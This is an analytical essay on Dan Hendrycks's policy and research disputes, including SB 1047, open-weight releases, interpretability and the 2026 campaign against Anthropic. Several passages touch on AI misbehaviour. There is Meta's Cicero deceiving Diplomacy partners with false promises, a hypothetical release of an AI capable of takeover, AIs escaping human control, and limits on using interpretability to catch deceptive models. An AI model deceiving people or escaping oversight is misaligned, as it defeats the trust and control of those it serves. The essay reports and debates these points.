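Limited market evidence also suggests that investors did not expect the bill to be a disaster for AI companies. Astral Codex Ten noted that prediction markets gave it a 33% chance of becoming law on the day before the governor vetoed it. If investors had expected the law to cut AI companies' value by 10%, the veto should have raised those companies' shares by about 3%. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. One day of trading can't rule out a small effect, and most startups have no share price.

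The firm's better objection was that there was no agreed way to test a model for catastrophic risk. Auditors would have had no standard measures to apply, and only lawsuits would have given "reasonable care" a precise meaning. The bill's supporters mostly replied, correctly, that courts handle this in other industries, but that process can take years.

### Gray Swan and the conflict of interest

On 2 July 2024 Hendrycks testified for the bill before a committee in Sacramento. Two weeks later Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded, launched publicly with two AI safety products. Pirate Wires connected the two events, arguing that the bill would require audits of large models and that Hendrycks stood to profit from a market he was helping to create.

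He replied on X the day after the launch that the audits in SB 1047 were like those of the accounting firm PwC ("did you actually do the stuff you said you did") and did not assess whether the testing had been good enough. He added that offering such audits was "not the intention or the plan" for Gray Swan and that he was not involved in any such work.

Pirate Wires called this "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". It argued that an auditor like PwC would need test results, which Gray Swan's tool Shade could produce. The company's website also gave Hendrycks's title as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", though he had described himself on X as an advisor. The point about test results is a good one, because a law that makes companies test their models will probably increase sales of testing tools, whoever does the audit. The claim that Gray Swan could gain "enormous power" by setting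 safety standards was much more speculative, and Pirate Wires had to correct its account of how the bill treated auditors.

On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) said that it took no position on SB 1047, would not design products to satisfy the bill's auditing rules, and had a business model "independent from the provisions of the bill". It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid advisor. "I divested in order to send a clear signal," he told TechCrunch. He challenged the billionaire investors who opposed the bill to do the same if their motives were pure.

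They were never going to, since investing in AI companies is their business. But the comparison was fair on disclosure. As Lovely noted, Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li had attacked the bill in Fortune without mentioning that a16z backed her startup.

Because he divested, Hendrycks could not profit from Gray Swan shares after July 2024 if the bill became law. But he had held them while he was promoting the bill, and he went on advising the company. Astral Codex Ten first wrote that he had given away about $20 million in equity, then explained in a footnote that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less and that the $20 million was xAI equity that Hendrycks says he turned down. One Astral Codex Ten reader maintained that the conflict of interest had been real. It was real but modest, and Hendrycks would have looked better if he had sold his shares before he testified.

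### Open weights

Hendrycks also faced accusations of hidden aims that went beyond Gray Swan. In May 2024 the technology writer Daniel Jeffries posted that he had listened to Hendrycks for several hours and found him "charming, measured, intelligent and incredibly dangerous". Jeffries was convinced that the bill's real purpose was to destroy open-source AI and that Hendrycks was lying when he said it protected open models.

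Jeffries relied on two passages in the bill. The first required developers to be able to shut a model down. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run copies that the developer cannot switch off. Wiener replied that he had never meant the requirement to cover those copies, and he amended the bill to say so. In August, Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the amendment exempted only modified copies outside the developer's control, so the requirement still covered unmodified ones. The final text fixed this.

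The other passage, which made developers responsible for what their model could do after someone else fine-tuned it, was harder to fix. Suppose Meta spends $200 million on a model and publishes the weights, and a startup spends $2 million fine-tuning it. Under the final bill, the startup had no duties because it had spent less than $10 million, but Meta had to take reasonable care over the fine-tuned version as well. The rule that protected startups therefore left the original developer responsible for changes it couldn't see or prevent, whereas a company that keeps its weights private can watch how customers use the model and cut them off.

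Two months before Jeffries's post, xAI published the weights of Grok-1, and Hendrycks posted that the benefits outweighed the risks. He wrote that the model posed no severe danger of helping with biological or cyber weapons, and that wider access would help society prepare for more capable systems. He was advising xAI at the time, so he had little to lose by supporting the release, but his post is still hard to reconcile with a wish to destroy open-source AI.

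The post implies a threshold that depends on what a model can do. Publishing weights is irreversible, and fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, so the developer has to consider what the model could do for someone who had stripped out its safeguards. Publishing is fine if the model would help that person little more than a search engine would, but the developer should keep the weights private if the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, however useful it is otherwise.

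SB 1047 worked in roughly the same way. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the campaign for the bill, said developers could publish even a covered model if they tested it and reasonably judged it safe enough, which is far from a ban on open models. But Hendrycks expects models to become much more dangerous, so he must expect that developers will one day have to stop publishing the most capable ones. Jeffries was wrong about the secret plan, but he had reason to think the bill's logic would lead there. Hendrycks's post about Grok-1 gave no number or test for deciding when a model had become too dangerous to publish.

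### LeCun

Hendrycks had already criticised Meta's research in November 2022, when the company announced Cicero, an AI for the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private and often betray each other. He replied to Meta that the project rewarded building deceptive models. Meta said that it had trained Cicero to be largely honest with its partners. A 2024 survey of AI deception that Hendrycks co-wrote disputed this, using Meta's own game records. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England and then falsely promised to protect England.

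LeCun entered the dispute over SB 1047 in June 2024, when he asked whether the bill would mean the end of California's technology industry. "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die," he wrote, in a passage Lovely quotes. He reasoned that startups depend on open models, which large companies would stop releasing if the law made those companies responsible for changes other people made to the models. This argument is stronger than the claim that the bill regulated startups, because it can be true even if the bill does not apply to them.

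LeCun attacked Hendrycks on 1 July. According to Benzinga's *Meta, Google Slam California's AI Safety Bill*, he called the bill's author an "apocalyptic cult guru" posing as the director of an academic think tank, and referred to a video clip of Hendrycks talking about AI risk. He almost certainly meant Hendrycks, although the bill's legal author was Wiener. *Yann LeCun Labels California SB1047 Author as "Doomsday Cult Master"* (2024), from another news site, wrongly named his target as Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer known for criticising AI doom campaigns.

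LeCun rebuked the bill's supporters again while it awaited the governor's signature, VentureBeat reported. There is no documented reply from Hendrycks to the "cult guru" post, or any sustained exchange between the two men, so "quarrel" overstates the dispute. LeCun also thinks that fears of extinction from AI are baseless, and on that view any harm to open models brings no benefit in return. Amending the bill could not have resolved that disagreement.

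His prediction about Meta partly came true even without the bill. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported that by 2026 the company had become much more closed and Chinese laboratories led in open models. Evidently a company can have reasons unrelated to Californian law for keeping its weights private.

### The veto and what followed

The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, writing that its focus on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. a16z had made nearly the opposite complaint, that the bill would reach too many small companies. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone sincerely held Newsom's view and blamed lobbying by his donors, including the investor Ron Conway.

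After the veto, Hendrycks posted about the odd coalition behind the bill, which included Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and progressive campaigners. Some opponents were conciliatory. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had argued against SB 1047, told the Lawfare podcast that transparency about safety plans was "just a good idea in general for the industry". He suggested splitting the bill into smaller parts, such as transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers.

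Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was quite close to that. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million |
| Damage that counts as catastrophic | $500 million | $1 billion |
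| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation would have been $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, ten times the limit in SB 53. SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe their precautions and penalizes them if they break those commitments or hide an incident, but it does not require them to withhold a dangerous model. Anthropic supported SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis lists Encode Justice as a sponsor of the bill, but not CAIS.

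Attacks on the motives of AI safety groups continued in October 2025, when David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, and Jason Kwon of OpenAI suggested that some groups were serving themselves or billionaire backers. Zeff compared these claims with the rumours about SB 1047. a16z had moved into electoral politics that August, when it helped to launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favour strict state rules on AI.

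SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The month before, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, which would take Congress or the courts.

LeCun, who has since left Meta, remains just as critical. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in 2026, he accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to French Tech Journal. By then Hendrycks was also attacking Anthropic, for different reasons, and some open-source and e/acc figures had sided with him.

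## Disputes with alignment researchers and with Anthropic

Hendrycks shares most of Anthropic's fears about AI but complains that the company is making the danger worse, whereas LeCun distrusts Anthropic because he thinks its fears are baseless. Some of Hendrycks's disagreements with the company, and with alignment researchers generally, began as arguments about which research is worth doing.

### Mechanistic interpretability

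Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Anthropic has long been one of the field's main backers. In April 2025 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. A few weeks later Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in the online magazine AI Frontiers that the whole effort was misguided.

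Hendrycks and Hiscott reasoned that a large model has billions of parameters, while a person can only hold a short explanation in mind. Explaining the model through its individual parts therefore means leaving out nearly everything, and what is left may not predict much. They compared AI models to weather and brains, whose behaviour comes from a huge number of small interactions. Meteorologists forecast storms from pressure and temperature, without following individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted researchers to work similarly from the top down, starting with patterns of activity spread across many neurons. Hendrycks had helped develop one such method, representation engineering, in 2023, so he was also recommending his own line of work.

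They also argued that the field had a poor record. The best recent example was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to break a model's activity into many "features", hoping that each stands for one idea. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that a much simpler classifier spotted harmful requests better, and the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

Neel Nanda, who leads that team, conceded in May 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find a deceptive AI, but argued that it was worth having as one safeguard among several because no other known method would reliably find one either. That December his team gave up full reverse-engineering as its goal and turned to problems where it could measure progress. He and Hendrycks mostly differ over what to conclude from the failures. The weather comparison is a good reason to doubt that anyone will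 ever explain a whole model by its parts, but partial explanations can still be useful. For example, doctors know which mutation causes sickle-cell disease without understanding everything else in a cell.

Anthropic's interpretability team moved in the same direction on 3 December 2026. Jack Lindsey wrote that it would put less effort into fully explaining neural networks, which had proved difficult, and more into safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Hendrycks had predicted that difficulty. But Lindsey also reported progress in translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already bases monitors in production on such tools. This favours Nanda, since it means looking inside a model can help before anyone fully understands it. It also somewhat supports Hendrycks's preference for working from the top down, if the tools use broad patterns of activity rather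 than single parts. Lindsey added that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Nanda had said the same in 2025, and it makes Amodei's 2027 goal look out of reach.

### Grok 4

Hendrycks was on the defensive in July 2025, when xAI, which he was advising, released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report. Other leading developers usually describe their tests in a system card or model card. TechCrunch reported that Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and that Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". Both worked for competitors, but it was easy to check whether xAI had published a report.

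Hendrycks replied on X that xAI had done "dangerous capability evaluations" on Grok 4, which test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. His reply addressed the suspicion that xAI had done no testing, but not Marks's complaint about documentation. xAI had kept the results to itself, so nobody outside the company could judge the tests.

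xAI published a model card that August, about six weeks after the release. It covered biological and cyber risks as well as dishonesty, partly through benchmarks that CAIS had helped to make. The card supports what Hendrycks had said about testing, but it came too late to inform anyone's decision about using the model in its first weeks. A year earlier Hendrycks had backed SB 1047, which would have forced developers to publish their safety plans, so he was in an awkward position to defend xAI's silence.

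### *Suicidal Compassion* and eigenism

Hendrycks also criticizes Anthropic for what its staff believe. In the September 2026 essay *Suicidal Compassion*, he criticizes total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. On this view, a unit of pleasure counts the same whoever feels it. If AIs turn out to be sentient and can feel more pleasure than people for the same resources, giving them nearly everything would produce the largest total.

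The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries" and describe a compromise that leaves humans 0.01% of resources and gives the AIs the rest. Hendrycks thinks this reveals a priority for AIs over humans even though the humans survive, because nobody can control the outcome that precisely. He worries about what could follow a public vote to keep AIs under human control. A utilitarian at an AI company who doesn't want anyone to die might still see the vote as a terrible loss of future happiness and release an AI capable of taking over, accepting some risk of extinction.

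The weakest part of the essay is its evidence about people. Hendrycks notes that Amodei shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, a founder of effective altruist organisations who now works at Anthropic, and that Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's personality, was once married to the philosopher William MacAskill, another founder of the movement. These ties are poor evidence that any of them would gamble with extinction, and Hendrycks allows that perhaps none of them would endorse it. His figures for the industry are one person's estimates. Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and about 5% because AIs would be fitter to survive.

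Even so, Hendrycks calls utilitarian influence an "insider threat" and suggests the government might block it once AI development depends less on human talent. He doesn't explain how officials would identify utilitarians, or what would stop officials from using the same power against people with other beliefs.

Hendrycks prefers a theory called eigenism, in which each person weights the wellbeing of others by how closely connected they are. Write w for an individual's wellbeing and c for the strength of the connection, from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, the two theories add things up differently:

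Utilitarian total = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Eigenist total = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ

Suppose 100 people have a wellbeing of 5 each and 1,000 AIs have 10 each. The utilitarian total is 500 for the people and 10,000 for the AIs. If someone's connection is 0.5 to each person and 0.01 to each AI, the weighted totals are 250 and 100, so the people outweigh the AIs. But a million such AIs would total 100,000 at the same weight. Eigenism protects humanity from a very large population of happy AIs only if the weights shrink as the population grows, or if the total for strangers is capped.

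Effective altruists who discussed the essay online raised more basic objections. One complained that Hendrycks assumes impartiality must be wrong because he dislikes its conclusions, and pointed out that slave owners, who were in the wrong, would have disliked them too. Another said that connection is an uncomfortable basis for morality, since people often feel closer to others of their own sex, race or nation. This commenter also cited a table in the eigenism paper that apparently gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. A cap on the combined weight of strangers would stop the AIs from outweighing everyone else, but it also produces results like the one in the table.

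The slavery comparison is a good answer to the philosophical argument. Philosophers test theories against strong intuitions, but an intuition that favours one's own group deserves extra suspicion. The comparison is less effective against Hendrycks's political argument, that a few employees should not stake everyone's survival on a moral theory most people reject. That argument would hold even if the theory were true. The commenters also noted that a utilitarian has ordinary reasons to keep humans in charge, since AIs may have no feelings, and an AI that escaped control would pursue whatever goals it had rather than anyone's happiness.

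### The MisAnthropic Statement

Ten weeks later, Hendrycks turned from the beliefs of Anthropic's staff to the company's conduct. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS and its allies published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories write that Anthropic "warns that recursively self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control" (that is, AI that does the work of building better AI) but is racing to build it anyway. They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

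The press release from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes CAIS as joining "a rare coalition", which understates its role. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that CAIS had led the statement, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. It had no visible effect on Anthropic's initial public offering, the largest ever, which raised over $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

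The coalition was unusual. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, signed alongside Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Rumman Chowdhury, who works on the present harms of AI, also signed, as did David Krueger, whom Hendrycks had credited with the idea for the extinction statement. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, signed too. Hendrycks had quoted him in *Suicidal Compassion* as an example of people who think AIs should replace humans.

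In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports Hendrycks as saying that "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," but that they were all alarmed by a company that had convinced itself everyone would be better off if it won. A statement they can all sign has to leave out what Anthropic should do, because Soares would like the company to help stop the race and Verdon would like everyone to go faster.

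Hendrycks also posted that safety groups agreed with the statement in private but feared for their funding. He didn't name any of them, so nobody can check this. The fear would be understandable, because Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, and some of it will probably go to AI safety. The heads of the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI Global did sign the statement.

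### The three charges

Constantin summarises three specific charges that CAIS made. One is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. The company's own figures support much of this. Infobae reported that Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. A month earlier, Anthropic had estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised that work, so it falls short of AI building its successors alone, but it is clearly a step in that direction. A company selling shares also has to tell investors how it operates, so the contradiction lies more in what Anthropic does than in what it tells investors.

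CAIS also says that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. This is basically right, though "quietly" is unfair because Anthropic announced the new version itself. In the original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The Next Web wrote in June 2026 that the company had since weakened that pledge in order to keep pace with competitors.

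The case for loosening such promises is that a developer who stops alone will fall behind and barely reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes the result as a "vicious cycle", in which looser commitments speed up the race and a faster race gives everyone a reason to loosen them further. Both points can be true. A promise to pause regardless of what others do is hard to keep, so competitors and governments could have learned something from it.

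On 30 November, twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This shows that Anthropic can still hold back on its own, which counts against the picture of a company that only races. But it can end this voluntary delay when it likes, whereas its old policy had named conditions in advance. Smaller research also continues, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

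The evidence is most mixed for the charge that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The requirement that the risk be imminent would be hard to meet. For example, a model that could help someone make a pathogen over the next year poses a foreseeable danger, but lawyers could argue for a long time over whether that danger is imminent.

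Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the draft only put the company's published policy ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that circulating a bill means asking for what is in it. Within days Anthropic said it would revise the text, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

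Amodei gave a fuller answer in early December, though to a different critic, Charlie Bullock of the legal institute LawAI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered it in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). Amodei took responsibility for the draft and admitted that its section overriding state laws was too broad. He said he had never read it himself because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill, which is an odd defence given that his staff had given the text to lawmakers. He also said that in 2024 he had personally drafted possible alternative structures for SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, because he believed a veto was nearly certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral.

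But Amodei also said that Anthropic has paid for opposition to Leading the Future, the political group a16z helped launch, and has pushed for laws stronger than SB 53 in several states. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* supports part of his account. It reported that Anthropic was at odds with its rivals over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. SB 53 requires no outside audit. Anthropic seems to support fairly strict state rules, but it also circulated a federal draft that would have overridden many of them. The statement is right that Anthropic lobbied, but "self-serving" describes only part of the company's record.

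### Motives on both sides

Anthropic's defenders dispute the suggestion that it talks about danger for profit. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, written a month before the statement, Alexander (2026) pointed out that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cited a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. This is persuasive evidence that the warnings are sincere. But Hendrycks's complaint applies equally to sincere people, and perhaps more strongly, because people who believe only their company can be trusted always have an excuse to expand it.

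Ivan Vendrov, who used to work at Anthropic, had made that case in October. *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026) describes an organisation built to gain power as long as it doesn't look like the bad guys, especially next to OpenAI. Vendrov also thought that many of its staff were wholeheartedly trying to do good and that it had made real sacrifices. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Soares, posting as So8res, was unsure whether it can be right to build such a dangerous technology because others would do it less safely. But he was sure that anyone who tries must also do everything possible to change the situation that forces the choice, and he thought Anthropic was failing to do this.

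Mowshowitz (2026) took a milder view in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, arguing that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. That seems closer to the evidence than "not a safe AI company", which suggests that a safe one exists elsewhere. The signatories acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and say they single it out because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. This explains why they accuse it of hypocrisy, but it also means that a developer can avoid the accusation by making no promises about safety.

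A critic could fairly ask why Hendrycks had never campaigned against the companies he advised as he did against Anthropic. In 2025 he spoke for xAI, which released a model without publishing safety results. The following year he led the campaign against Anthropic, which publishes long reports on its models. He had also advised Meta, another of Anthropic's competitors. The signatories included Igor Babuschkin, who had recruited him to xAI and now runs another AI company. None of this makes the three charges false, and Hendrycks had taken almost no money from xAI.

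He was still advising AI companies until the day the statement appeared. Hendrycks has since posted that he no longer does.
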